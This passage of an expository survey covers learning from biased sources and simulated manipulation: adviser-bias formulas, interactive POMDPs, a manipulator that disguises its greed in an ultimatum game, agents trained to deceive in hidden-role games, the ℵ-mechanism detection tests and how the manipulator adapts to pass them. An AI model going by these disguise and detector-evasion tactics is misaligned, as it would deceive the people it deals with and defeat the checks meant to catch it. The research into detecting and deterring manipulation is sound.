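A client who ignored the adviser would have a mean squared error of 1. Fixed trust can produce a much larger error. Learned distrust gives the reports a weight of $1/(1+s^2+b^2)$, which is the best weight for a client who multiplies the reports by a constant and subtracts nothing, so its error never exceeds 1. Some error always remains, because the client still moves partway towards reports that are too high on average.

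A client who knew the bias could subtract it. As long as the bias stayed constant, the client's mean squared error would then be 0.5 in every row, the same as with an honest adviser.

The average error is largest at a moderate bias, $b = \sqrt{1+s^2}$, or about 1.4 here. An adviser who profits from overestimates would therefore exaggerate by that amount and no more, because beyond it the client's trust falls faster than the exaggeration grows.

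### The familiar source as a yardstick

Often the client never learns the true worth, and can only compare one adviser with another. He, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Misspecified Model Estimation and Its Impact on Predictions*, study this case. Each source's report on a product is the sum of three terms,

$$X_j = b_j + \omega + \varepsilon_j ,$$

where $b_j$ is the source's constant bias, $\omega$ is the product's true worth, and $\varepsilon_j$ is a random error. The receiver holds firm beliefs about the biases of some familiar sources, and those beliefs may be false. It estimates the biases of the other sources from a very long series of reports, and then uses all the sources to forecast $\omega$.

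Suppose the client is certain that an old adviser is unbiased, but this adviser overstates worth by 1 on average. A new adviser is unbiased, but the client has to work that out. True worth has mean 0 and variance 1, each adviser's errors have variance 1, and the client knows these variances.

The old adviser's reports average 1, where the client expected 0. The client won't consider that he exaggerates, so the excess must come from better products than usual or from random errors that happened to be high. Product quality and the errors both have variance 1, so the best fit is 0.5 from each. But the new adviser's reports average 0, so the client concludes that she understates product quality by 0.5. The client adds 0.5 to her figures, which makes the forecasts 0.5 too high.

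The old adviser has become the yardstick for measuring the new one, and his bias reappears as her fault. The general formula is short. Let $\Delta_i$ be the believed bias of familiar source $i$ minus its true bias, and let $\nu_i$ be the inverse of its error variance. If the sources' errors are independent, the estimated bias of every newcomer is off by

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\sum_i \nu_i\Delta_i}{1+\sum_i \nu_i},$$

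with the sums running over the familiar sources only, and the forecasts are off by $-\bar\Delta$. In the example $\Delta = -1$ and $\nu = 1$, which gives $-0.5$ for the newcomer and $+0.5$ for the forecasts.

The client could notice that something is wrong, because the forecasts average 0.5 while the client's model predicts an average of 0. This check wouldn't reveal which adviser was responsible.

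He and colleagues apply the model to a manager who reads performance ratings. If senior raters are prejudiced against minority workers and the manager thinks they are neutral, the manager underestimates those workers and thinks fair junior raters are lenient. They also suggest that a voter who grew up with one partisan news channel may come to see every unfamiliar outlet as slanted. They cite an experiment in which students read a balanced story about their college football team and thought it favoured the rival, even when they believed it came from a neutral town's newspaper. This result fits the yardstick effect, but loyalty to the team would also explain it.

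*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* describes a related problem in statistical estimates that use a language model's labels, which researchers check against human ones. If the human labels are noisy, they weaken the estimated effect by a factor equal to their reliability, so an effect of 1 looks like 0.8 when reliability is 0.8. Correcting the model's labels to match the human ones pulls the estimate towards 0.8, and collecting more human labels doesn't close the gap between 0.8 and 1.

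### Which extra sources help

Adding newcomers leaves the average error at 0.5, because they do not appear in the formula for $\bar\Delta$. The client has to estimate each newcomer's bias, and some estimate will fit any average level of her reports. Her average therefore gives the client no evidence about whether the old adviser exaggerates.

Newcomers do help the client tell a good product from a bad one. The mean squared error is 0.58 with one newcomer and 0.33 with ten. In both cases, 0.25 of the error comes from the constant overestimate. With enough newcomers, the client would track changes in value almost perfectly, but every estimate would still be 0.5 too high.

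A source helps more if the client already knows its bias. If the client is certain of one other adviser's bias, and right about it, the average error falls to 1/3. With ten such advisers, it falls to 1/12. An independent appraiser with a published record would therefore be more useful here than many advisers whose biases the client doesn't know.

Giving the receiver another possible explanation for the yardstick's high or low readings also reduces the error. Suppose two junior raters share the same unknown bias, and the company sends one of them and the prejudiced senior rater on a training course. The manager has to estimate the course's effect on the ratings, and can now attribute part of the senior rater's low scores to it. With all variances equal to 1, the error in the manager's predictions falls from 0.5 to 0.25, even if the course had no effect. If every rater takes the course, the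 error disappears. If only the junior raters take it, the error stays at 0.5, because the manager has no new explanation for the senior rater's scores.

Kornemann (2026), in *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners*, shows that an additional source the receiver understands correctly can't do harm if the receiver is learning a single fixed quantity. If there are several quantities, any such source can do harm when the receiver is mistaken about the other sources in a particular way.

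In one of Kornemann's examples, an investor receives two accurate reports, one giving the return on asset 1 and the other giving the average return on assets 1 and 2. The investor wrongly believes, perhaps because of fees, that both reports count asset 1's return at twice what an investor could actually earn. If the true returns are 6% and 4%, the investor estimates 3% and 4%. Now a third source, which the investor understands correctly, reports that the two returns add up to 10%. The estimates that best fit all three reports are about 2.9% and 6.6%. Their sum is much closer to the true total than before, but each estimate is further from its true value. The investor raised the estimate for asset 2 because raising the one for asset 1 would have clashed with both earlier reports.

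Anyone who wants to help such a receiver needs to know how it interprets its other sources. Kornemann shows that this knowledge is enough to design a source that never does harm, but that knowing only the other sources' true accuracy is not enough.

### When the receiver learns the variances too

So far the client knew how noisy each adviser was. If the client has to learn that as well, the results for one adviser and for several fit together. Write $\Delta$ for the list of errors in the client's beliefs about the sources' biases, familiar and new, and $\Sigma$ for the true covariance matrix of the reports. He and colleagues show that the client comes to believe in the matrix

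$$\hat\Sigma = \Sigma + \Delta\Delta^{\mathsf T}.$$

In the example, $\Delta = (-1,\,-0.5)$, and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The perceived variance of the old adviser's reports rises from 2 to 3. True worth accounts for 1 of that, so the client thinks the old adviser's errors have variance 2, which is again $s^2+b^2$. The new adviser also looks a little noisier than she is, because the client has misjudged her bias too.

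The client now multiplies the old adviser's figures by 1/6 instead of 1/3, and still multiplies the new adviser's by 1/3. The average forecast error drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the mean squared error drops from 0.58 to 0.50. If the client had known both biases, the mean squared error would have been 0.33.

Heidhues and colleagues proved that a receiver who learns the covariances reaches the same conclusions about everything else as one who knew them from the start. The client trusts the old adviser less but still believes that the new one understates by 0.5.

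### Corrections that backfire

The false belief about the old adviser causes all this, but correcting it only partly can increase the average error. Suppose an adviser overstates by 3, and someone persuades the client that he overstates by 1.5. The client subtracts 1.5, which leaves an unexplained bias of 1.5. If the client learns the variance, the average error rises from 0.27 to 0.35, as the table above shows. The adviser's remaining errors now look smaller, so the client increases the weight on his reports from 1/11 to about 1/4, which more than offsets the halving of the bias.

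This correction still reduces the mean squared error, from 0.91 to 0.76, and it always does so when one source is misjudged. The client therefore gets more accurate estimates, and is worse off only where consistent overestimation is what costs money.

When a client misjudges two sources, learning the truth about only one can make the forecasts worse. Suppose one old adviser overstates by 1, another understates by 1, and the client, who knows the variances, thinks both are unbiased. The two mistakes cancel, so the forecasts are right on average. If the client then learns the truth about the first adviser only, the forecasts become 1/3 too low on average, and the mean squared error rises from 0.33 to 0.44.

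Psychologists use "backfire effect" to mean something different, a correction that makes people hold a false belief more strongly. He and colleagues note that recent research has found this effect to be weaker than earlier studies suggested. In their model, the correction does improve the belief as intended, but it may not improve the forecasts.

Forecasts can also get worse when a familiar source becomes more careful. If the client knows the variances and the old adviser's error variance falls from 1 to 1/4, the forecast error rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because the client relies more on the adviser's figures, which are just as biased as before.

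Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, find a similar problem for a firm that misjudges how noisy its information is while searching. The firm errs both in predicting what it will learn and in interpreting what it has learned. These errors can offset each other, so fixing only one may lead to worse decisions.

### Blame that moves elsewhere

He and colleagues build on a theorem that allows a single false belief. Heidhues and colleagues, who circulated a first draft in 2019, developed the theorem to explain prejudice. Their agent overestimates his own ability and is certain of that estimate. He sees how successful he and other people are, and knows that success depends on ability, luck, and perhaps discrimination between groups. He also gets noisy but unbiased evidence about the discrimination.

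Suppose he overrates himself by 1, all the error variances are 1, and one kind of discrimination helps his group exactly as much as it hurts another. His success keeps falling short of what he thinks he deserves, and he attributes part of the gap to discrimination. He ends up believing that his group gets 0.5 less help than it does. He then overrates the other members of his group by 0.5, because he thinks they succeeded with less help than they had, and underrates the other group by 0.5.

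Better evidence about one thing can increase the error about another. If two independent kinds of discrimination affect him equally, he misjudges each by 1/3. If he then gets much better evidence about the first kind, with an error variance of 0.1, his error about it drops to 0.05, but his error about the second kind rises to 0.48. Heidhues and colleagues call this *bias substitution*. Similarly, a client whose old adviser's products keep disappointing might blame the market until someone produces good market data, and then blame the bank.

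In another version, the agent's false belief is about a source of information. He starts with an open mind about his ability, but receives signals that overstate it by 1 and believes they are unbiased. With all the variances at 1, he overrates himself by 0.67 and misjudges discrimination by 0.33. If the variance of luck falls to 0.1, his results become a better guide to his ability. His overconfidence then falls to 0.52, but his error about discrimination rises to 0.48 because he can no longer attribute as much of his disappointing results to bad luck.

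### A bias that follows the stakes

These formulas assume that each source has a constant bias, but real sources often lean different ways on different occasions. He and colleagues contrast their model with one by Gentzkow and colleagues, in which a biased news source's reports vary with something irrelevant to the reader's decision. Such a source can be right on average and misleading on any given day, so subtracting a constant wouldn't help. Comparing several sources doesn't help much either if they all lean the same way at the same time. *CARE* (2026) finds this problem in language models that grade other models' answers. Hidden influences that the graders share can distort the combined score if the method for combining their scores assumes that only quality matters. The distortion grows with the strength of these influences relative to that of quality.

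A dishonest adviser can choose when to be biased. Suppose he is honest on nine visits out of ten and overstates by 3 on the tenth, when the client has the most money to invest. As at the start, the client finds out the true worth after each visit and is certain that the errors average zero. The average squared error is only $1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.9$, so the client multiplies his reports by $1/2.9$. On the important visits, the client's estimate is too high by $3/2.9$, or about 1.03. If the adviser overstated by 3 on every visit, the estimate would be too high by only 0.27.

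Suppose the client invests \$1,000 on each of 90 ordinary visits and \$100,000 on each of 10 important ones, and overpays by 1% of the investment for every unit of overestimate. Over the 100 visits, the adviser who always exaggerates costs the client about \$3,000, while the one who exaggerates only on the important visits costs the client about \$10,300.

Allowing for a constant bias barely helps. The client would estimate the bias at 0.3, the average over all visits, and subtract 0.3 every time. The estimates would then be about 0.96 too high on the important visits and 0.11 too low on the other visits, when the adviser was telling the truth.

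More generally, if the adviser lies on a share $p$ of visits, and always by the same amount, the largest average overestimate he can cause on those visits is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p\,(1+s^2)}}.$$

With $s^2=1$ this is 0.35 if the adviser lies every time, 1.1 if he lies on one visit in ten, and 3.5 if he lies on one in a hundred. Lower trust therefore protects the client least against rare lies. To reach 3.5 the adviser must lie by about 14 units, which any sensible client would question, but to reach 1.1 he must lie by only 4.5. An adviser who has never lied before does even better with a lie of a given size, because the client has learned only how careless he ordinarily is and so multiplies the first lie by 1/2.

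A client who estimated separate biases for large and small investments would find 3 for the large ones and 0 for the small ones, and could subtract the matching bias from each piece of advice. This correction would fail if the adviser began to base his lies on something other than the size of the investment.

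## Simulated games against a manipulator the receiver cannot represent

An adviser must model how a client learns in order to choose lies that the client's corrections will miss. Computer scientists have given simulated agents such models and had them play against agents with shallower models. In a simulation, the programmer knows the sender's real motive and can read the receiver's beliefs after every round, which nobody can do with a real client.

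### Interactive POMDPs

Many of these agents follow a design from *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005). The design extends the *POMDP*, or partially observable Markov decision process, which describes an agent that can't see the state of the world directly. The agent knows how its actions tend to change the state and which observations each state tends to produce. It keeps a probability for every state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. A POMDP can represent other agents' actions only as noise in the way the state changes.

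Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show how this lowers an agent's payoff, using a game in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The payoffs are 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After two growls from the left, an agent playing alone is 97% sure the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7 on average. In another version, a second player opens a door on one turn in five, which moves the tiger to a random door. An agent that treats this as noise is only 95% sure after the same two growls, and opening the door is worth 4.8. It also can't learn anything about the other player, however long they play together.

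An *interactive POMDP* adds the other agent to the state. If $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_j$ the set of possible models of agent $j$, then agent $i$ holds beliefs over the combined set

$$IS_i = S \times M_j .$$

Some models of $j$ are simple rules, such as one that makes every action equally likely. Others treat $j$ as a rational agent with beliefs and preferences. To update its beliefs, agent $i$ works out what $j$ would have done under each model, what $j$ would then have seen, and how that would have changed $j$'s beliefs. In this framework, an agent can change another's beliefs only by doing something the other observes, but this is enough for manipulation.

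Agent $j$ may have beliefs about $i$, whose beliefs concern $j$, so the nesting could go on forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prevent this by giving each agent a finite level, which formalises depth of mentalising. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and a level-$k$ agent considers others only up to level $k-1$.

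A sender deeper than the cut-off has prior probability zero by construction. Adding levels only moves the cut-off, and the computation grows exponentially. With $M$ models at each level, solving a level-$k$ agent means solving on the order of $M^k$ ordinary POMDPs, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand. The reflective class of strategies has no such cut-off, but nobody can compute with it.

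### The ultimatum game

In *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) built a sender of this deeper kind and had it play 12 rounds of an *ultimatum game*. In each round the sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way; if not, both get nothing.

The receiver considers three kinds of sender, none of which has a model of the receiver:

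- A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often, whatever the receiver does.
- A threshold sender tries to keep as much as it can, above a minimum of 0.1. It starts low and raises its offer after a rejection.
- Another threshold sender does the same with a minimum of 0.5.

Alon and colleagues number the depths from −1, so these senders have depth −1 and the receiver has depth 0. The receiver does well against a threshold sender. It recognises the type from the first one or two low offers, then rejects offers until the sender will go no higher. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on whether the receiver rejects the current one, so the receiver's best policy is to accept every offer.

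The manipulator has depth 1. It has the same goal as a threshold sender, but it can simulate the receiver's beliefs and see how each offer would change them. It finds that the receiver is easiest to exploit when the receiver thinks the sender is random, so it makes offers that encourage that belief.

Suppose the manipulator opens with an offer of 0.5, and the receiver initially considers the three sender types equally likely. All the agents choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones, and a temperature parameter sets how often. At the temperature of 0.1 that Alon and colleagues use, either threshold sender opens with 0 about 63% of the time and with 0.5 only 0.4% of the time, while a random sender offers 0.5 about 9% of the time. The offer of 0.5 therefore makes the receiver 91% sure that the sender is random, and it accepts.

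In the second round the manipulator drops its offer from 0.5 to 0.1. This makes the receiver certain that the sender is random, though a person might find the drop suspicious. A threshold sender, as Alon and colleagues describe it, keeps making the same offer once the receiver has accepted one. It would have offered 0.5 again, so an offer of 0.1 has probability zero under both threshold types. Under "random" it has probability 1/11, like every other offer. The probability of the threshold types therefore falls to zero, and no later offer can raise it.

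The manipulator can then offer 0.1 for the rest of the game. Under "random", every possible offer has the same surprisal, $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$ nats, just as every recommendation was equally surprising to the client who thought the adviser was tossing a coin. The receiver's belief is wrong in every round. On average, the manipulator keeps 40% more than the receiver expects if its own minimum is 0.1, and 70% more if its minimum is 0.5.

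The disguise depends on how the receiver expects a threshold sender to react when an offer is accepted. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses the same game but describes threshold senders as lowering their offers after an acceptance. If the receiver in the example expected that, each offer of 0.1 would be evidence of a threshold sender. By the fourth round it would think a threshold sender about twice as likely as a random one, and would have a reason to start rejecting offers.

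The trick still works in the paranoia study because the temperature there is a tenth as high. A threshold sender that could offer 0 would offer 0.1 only about once in 22,000 times. Each offer of 0.1 is therefore strong evidence that the sender is random, and the manipulator can open with an offer that low. At a temperature of 1, the receiver still mistook the manipulator for a random sender, but with less confidence.

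The receiver's hypothesis space includes senders who want to keep the money, since both threshold types do, but it doesn't include a sender who pursues that motive by planning what the receiver will believe. The receiver therefore mistakes a greedy sender for a random one. Rejecting offers is its only means of bargaining, and it sees no point in doing so because it thinks the sender won't respond.

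### Feigning interest in the wrong item

A manipulator can also make its motive look like a different preference. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer and a seller who meet once. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, and its payoff falls by the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and knows the distances, but not the buyer's tastes. It then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. The two distances always add up to 10, as do the two prices and the buyer's values for the two fruits.

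The simplest seller assumes that the buyer just takes whichever fruit is worth more after subtracting the distance walked. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. An unsuspecting buyer would walk to the orange and gain 0.5. The seller would conclude that the buyer values the orange at more than 9 and charge about 9, which leaves the buyer another 0.5 from the purchase.

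A buyer who can simulate the seller takes the apple instead and loses 0.5. The seller now knows only that the apple is worth more than 1, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that the buyer prefers apples. It prices both fruits at about 5. The buyer gets the orange for 4.5 less than its value, and ends up with a total of 4 instead of 1. (These figures leave out the randomness that the study builds into the buyer's choices.)

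Alon and colleagues also gave the seller a deeper model that includes the scheming buyer. This seller knows that such a buyer takes a nearby apple whatever its tastes, so it ignores the choice and prices the fruits equally, which in the example would still be at about 5. The seller no longer holds a false belief, but it can't infer the buyer's real taste from an action that every buyer would take. It learns more when the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, because only a strong preference would justify the trip. A buyer with an even deeper model finds few opportunities to deceive this seller.

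Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents to exploit the same kind of ambiguity. In their game, soldiers from rival teams move around a map without knowing who belongs to which team, but the observers' models include each agent's true role as a possibility. The deceiving agent received a bonus of $-\ln\rho$, where $\rho$ is the factor by which an action would multiply an observer's probability of the agent's true role. It therefore gained by acting in ways that better fitted some other role. The bonus improved both its deception and its results in the game.

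### Testing every hypothesis at once

The receiver in the ultimatum game can't add a deeper sender to its model, but it could notice that none of the senders in its model plays like this one. The posterior doesn't show this because it only ranks the models under consideration, as the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) therefore proposes testing one hypothesis on its own. The program samples the actions the other agent would have taken if the hypothesis were true, and rejects the hypothesis if the real actions score too differently from the samples. An agent that keeps rejecting its hypothesis could look for another one, or use a *maximin* strategy, the one with the best worst-case result.

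In their manipulation study, Alon and colleagues turn this idea into a full defence called the ℵ-mechanism (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph). After every round, the receiver applies two tests to each type of sender in its model.

If a type's actions don't depend on the history, the receiver can test it by comparing how often the sender makes each offer with how often that type should. A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of 12 offers, but very few of those sequences consist almost entirely of one offer. Information theorists call a sequence *typical* if its statistics are close to what the source should produce. The manipulator above makes 92% of its offers at 0.1, where a random sender would make 9%.

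Counting is not enough for types that respond to the receiver, such as the threshold senders, so Alon and colleagues also use the file-compression program gzip. The receiver simulates many games with each type, compresses each simulated sequence of offers, and checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A long run of identical offers compresses much better than a random sequence.

The other test uses the receiver's own earnings. The receiver simulates the total it would have earned by now from each type, and checks whether its actual total falls within a central range of the simulated totals. Twelve offers from a random sender add up to 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A receiver who accepted 0.5 once and 0.1 eleven times has 1.6, about four standard deviations below that average. This test is useful because a manipulator in a game like this gains at the receiver's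 expense, so the loss shows up in the receiver's total even if the manipulator hides its method.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test. If no type is left, it switches to what Alon and colleagues call an *out-of-belief policy*, which doesn't depend on any belief about the sender. Unlike Norman's players, who replaced a failed belief with a new one, this receiver stops trying to explain the sender.

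In the ultimatum game, the out-of-belief policy is to reject every offer until the game ends, which game theorists call a *grim trigger*. When the receiver rejects an offer of 0.1, it loses 0.1 and the sender loses 0.9. Alon and colleagues based the idea partly on how people sometimes withdraw from trust games when a partner irritates them. The threat works because the manipulator can simulate the receiver, predict which offers would trigger the punishment, and avoid them. A sender with no model of the receiver wouldn't foresee the punishment.

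### How the manipulator adapts

In the simulations, the manipulator knows exactly how the tests work. It still pretends to be random, but it now has to do so more convincingly, by varying its offers so that they don't compress too well and including enough generous ones to keep the receiver's total in the permitted range. At one setting of the tests, this cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. When pretending is no longer worthwhile, the manipulator makes an offer that sets off the alarm and ends the game. The manipulator with a minimum of 0.5 often has no profitable way to pass the tests, and then it doesn't deal with the receiver at all.

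A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean the receiver earns more, since both players can lose if the game ends early. Alon and colleagues tried five values for the strictness of each test. Some combinations left the receiver's earnings against the low-minimum manipulator about the same as without the defence, and others cut them by more than half. Alon and colleagues describe the outcome as fairer but potentially less lucrative. In the journal version, *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) likewise emphasise more equal outcomes and less exploitation.

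The tests also raise false alarms against senders who are random. As written, the algorithm accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated ones in the setting that produced the 40% reduction. A random sender falls outside that range about 60% of the time at any given check, and one failure rules it out for good. The receiver then rejects offers averaging 0.5 from a sender that meant no harm and won't respond to the punishment.

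A manipulator can steer the receiver's total into the accepted range, while the truly random sender it imitates gets there only by chance. A very strict test may therefore exclude more honest senders than dishonest ones. No setting in the simulations was best against the random sender and both manipulators, and the receiver doesn't know in advance which of the three it will meet.

A client could use the earnings test on an adviser without understanding commissions, by comparing the returns so far with those an honest but careless adviser would typically produce. The test would help against steady exploitation but not a single late betrayal. Alon and colleagues say the defence should cover that case too, but their game has equal stakes in every round.

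### A game with nothing to share

Alon and colleagues ran a second test in a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks one of two payoff tables. The row player may know which table is in use, the column player doesn't, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. A simple row player who knows the table chooses the row with the higher average payoff. A column player of depth 0 can infer the table from that choice and pick a column where it loses nothing.

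A depth-1 row player bluffs by starting with the row that would make sense under the other table, and the column player then picks a column that loses 4 each time. But a depth-2 column player recognizes the bluff and picks the column that makes the row player lose 2. The row player has no hypothesis in which its bluff is recognized, so it attributes the strange choices to random error.

In the zero-sum game, the defence helps the bluffer, who plays the rows. The bluffer can't use the earnings test because the payoffs are hidden, but it can detect that the deeper column player's choices are untypical of every opponent in its model. It then switches to the row with the best worst-case payoff, which is also the row an honest player would choose, and the column player's best reply gives both players zero. This fallback guarantees the bluffer a minimum payoff whatever the opponent is thinking,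 so a false alarm does less harm than in the ultimatum game, where the fallback destroys money both players could have had.

### Suspicion without a theory

The ℵ-mechanism can detect that something is wrong with the receiver's model, but not what. Alon and colleagues assume that the only possible fault is the sender's depth, so a receiver that finds no typical sender concludes that it has met a cleverer opponent and retaliates. But the mechanism would also trigger if the receiver's expectations about ordinary senders were slightly wrong, or if a sender made an innocent mistake. In the study's setup, it even triggers when the sender is more generous than any modelled type. The receiver could ignore unexpectedly good offers, but a manipulator might be making them to win its trust.

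Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive alarm to paranoia. A person with such an alarm would treat harmless behaviour as a threat without having worked out any particular scheme behind it. Psychiatrists have long suggested that false detection of anomalies may come before delusional beliefs, and the simulations provide a specific mechanism for this. But they include no patients, and any overly strict test will reject honest senders, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence about how paranoia arises.

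The paranoia study instead attributes the problem to a model that is too deep. Its receiver has depth 2 and expects every sender to be either random or a manipulator of depth 1. Because a manipulator might pretend to be random, this receiver needs about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a receiver of depth 0.

The receiver does worse against a plain threshold sender. The sender's opening offers are lower than a disguised manipulator would make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random and accepts most offers. The sender would raise its offers if the receiver rejected them, but the receiver never tries this. Like the client who never asks for an audit, it doesn't see the evidence that would correct its mistake.

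The two accounts predict opposite behaviour towards a simple, stingy partner. A receiver with an oversensitive alarm breaks off the game, while one with too deep a model keeps accepting bad offers. The paranoia study proposes an experiment in which people play the ultimatum game against computer partners that reason at different depths. It predicts that people with strong paranoid tendencies will more often reason too deeply about simple partners, but will do as well as others against partners that are trying to deceive them.

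## Simulated active-inference agents

In the ultimatum-game simulations, the programmers set a fixed temperature that determined how firmly each agent acted on its beliefs. The equivalent quantity in active inference is policy precision, which some agents adjust as they learn about a partner. Such an agent can be confident about a partner it has badly misjudged, or about one who is cheating it.

### How the agent models a partner

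In the agent's generative model, the hidden states include the partner's character or mood, the likelihood covers the partner's acts, and a transition model describes how the states change. The agent also has preferences over outcomes. It scores each plan $\pi$ by its *expected free energy* $G(\pi)$, which is low when the plan is likely to bring about preferred outcomes or to teach the agent something. It then chooses plans with probability

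$$P(\pi) \propto e^{-\gamma G(\pi)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the policy precision. If two plans differ by 1 in expected free energy, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at $\gamma = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\gamma = 4$.

The partner's motive can affect the agent's predictions only through the hidden states and the likelihood, so whoever designs these decides which motives the agent can attribute to the partner.

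### Four types of partner

Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, simulated an agent that plays a trust game with four partners. The agent starts each round with 10 units and invests an amount $a$ between 0 and 5 with one partner. If the partner cooperates, the investment triples and the two split it, so the agent ends with $10 + 0.5a$. If the partner defects, the agent ends with $10 - a$. Investing therefore yields an average gain only if the partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time.

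Each partner has a hidden type and a hidden stance towards the agent, which together set the probability of cooperation:

| Stance | Cooperator | Reciprocator | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Neutral | 80% | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| Hostile | 55% | 30% | 10% | 35% |

The stance depends on how the agent treats the partner. A trusting partner stays trusting 90% of the time after an investment of 5, but only 10% of the time after an investment of 0. Hostility fades slowly even if the agent keeps investing.

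The agent knows this table exactly and initially considers all four types equally likely, so its hypotheses always include the true type. But the types are patterns of response, and the model doesn't explain why an exploiter defects. The partners follow scripts and don't plan, so an exploiter here is much simpler than the manipulator in the ultimatum game.

The agent assumes that a partner's response does not depend on the size of the current investment, so a slightly cleverer partner would fall outside its model. Suppose a partner cooperates whenever the agent invests 2 units or less and defects on anything larger. Ignoring the investment's effect on stance, the agent's expected gain is proportional to the amount it invests, so it would want to invest either nothing or 5. While it invested nothing, it would see only cooperation, until it trusted the partner enough to invest 5 and lose it.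 After a few defections it would stop investing, and the cycle would start again. Investing 2 every round would earn 11 each time, but the agent would have no reason to keep doing so.

### Confidence in a predictable exploiter

For each partner, Shah and Pashea's agent keeps a separate estimate of how well its model is working. It looks up the probability $p$ that it had given to the partner's latest response and computes

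$$\phi = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{0.5},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the agent reacts. The signal is positive when the model predicted the response better than a coin toss would have. Positive signals gradually raise $\gamma$ for plans involving that partner, up to twice its baseline, and negative signals lower it, down to half.

This rule does not include payoffs. Suppose the agent has correctly identified everyone's type and stance, and $\alpha = 1$. A hostile exploiter, who defects 90% of the time, then produces an average signal of 0.37 per round, compared with 0.19 for a neutral cooperator, who cooperates 80% of the time. The agent becomes more confident about the exploiter, so it more consistently refuses to invest.

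This is confidence in the model, not trust in the exploiter. It also differs from the precision a client assigns to an adviser's reports, because raising $\gamma$ makes the agent act more firmly on its beliefs about the partner without changing those beliefs.

In 30 simulated runs of 200 rounds, policy precision had a correlation of −0.66 with surprisal (95% interval −0.77 to −0.49) and 0.09 with payoff (−0.11 to 0.29). Each figure controls for the other signal and for how often the agent met the partner. The correlation with surprisal is largely expected because the rule depends on surprisal, so it mainly confirms that the rule still works when the agent picks its own partners. Pooling the evidence from all four partners into a single confidence estimate weakened that correlation to −0.45.

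Shah and Pashea also ran a version that tracked confidence without using it. Letting confidence affect $\gamma$ made the agent's choices more decisive. Total payoff rose from 1,967 to 2,003, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9 to 84, so the gain may be due to chance.

### After a betrayal

In another experiment, one partner begins as a trusting exploiter, which cooperates 70% of the time, just often enough to make investing worthwhile. In round 31 it turns hostile and cooperates only 10% of the time. Shah and Pashea found that the agent's confidence from the earlier rounds kept influencing its choices after the switch, but they don't report for how long. This lag arises partly because the confidence estimate changes gradually and the agent cannot infer that its confidence is out of date.

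Despite the lag, the agent earned 58 units more over 120 rounds than an agent with fixed precision (95% interval 38 to 82), and it correctly identified partners' types and stances more often. Shah and Pashea attribute the better identification to the agent choosing different partners, which gave it different evidence.

Oddly, the confidence rule should also leave the agent more confident about the exploiter than it was before he betrayed it. Even a perfect model of the trusting exploiter would produce an average signal of only 0.08 per round, because his behaviour is hard to predict. The average rises to 0.37 once the agent has recognised that he is hostile.

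In a harsher version, a trusting cooperator becomes a hostile exploiter in round 81. The agent's model includes both types, but in the betrayal experiments it has no way to represent a partner changing type, so the true sequence of events has prior probability zero. Suppose the agent meets this partner in all of the first 80 rounds and always knows his stance. By round 80 it has about 16 nats of evidence that he is a cooperator rather than an exploiter. After the switch, each meeting provides about 0.45 nats of evidence in the other direction, so it takes about 35 more meetings to cancel the earlier evidence.

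Until then the agent takes him for a cooperator who has turned hostile. It could then waste further investments trying to win him back, which is worth doing with a cooperator but hardly with an exploiter. Shah and Pashea's default model, used outside the betrayal experiments, gives each partner a 5% chance of changing type every round. Under that assumption, the agent would need fewer than ten meetings to correct the mistake.

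### Partners whose goals the agent already knows

In other simulations, the agent already knows its partner's goal. Pitliya and colleagues gave the agent this goal in the corner-swapping test, along with a fixed model of how the partner would pursue it. They did the same in a test where two agents look for apples on a three-by-three grid. Both know there is an apple in one corner and are unsure about the rest. When neither has a model of the other, both go to that corner and only one gets the apple. When one has such a model, it predicts that the other will take that apple, searches elsewhere, and finds another.

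This agent takes the other's goal as given and only has to work out what the other believes. If the other walked away from the apple because it wanted something else, the agent would presumably conclude, wrongly, that the other did not know the apple was there. Pitliya and colleagues leave learning about others' preferences, and games where goals conflict, to future work.

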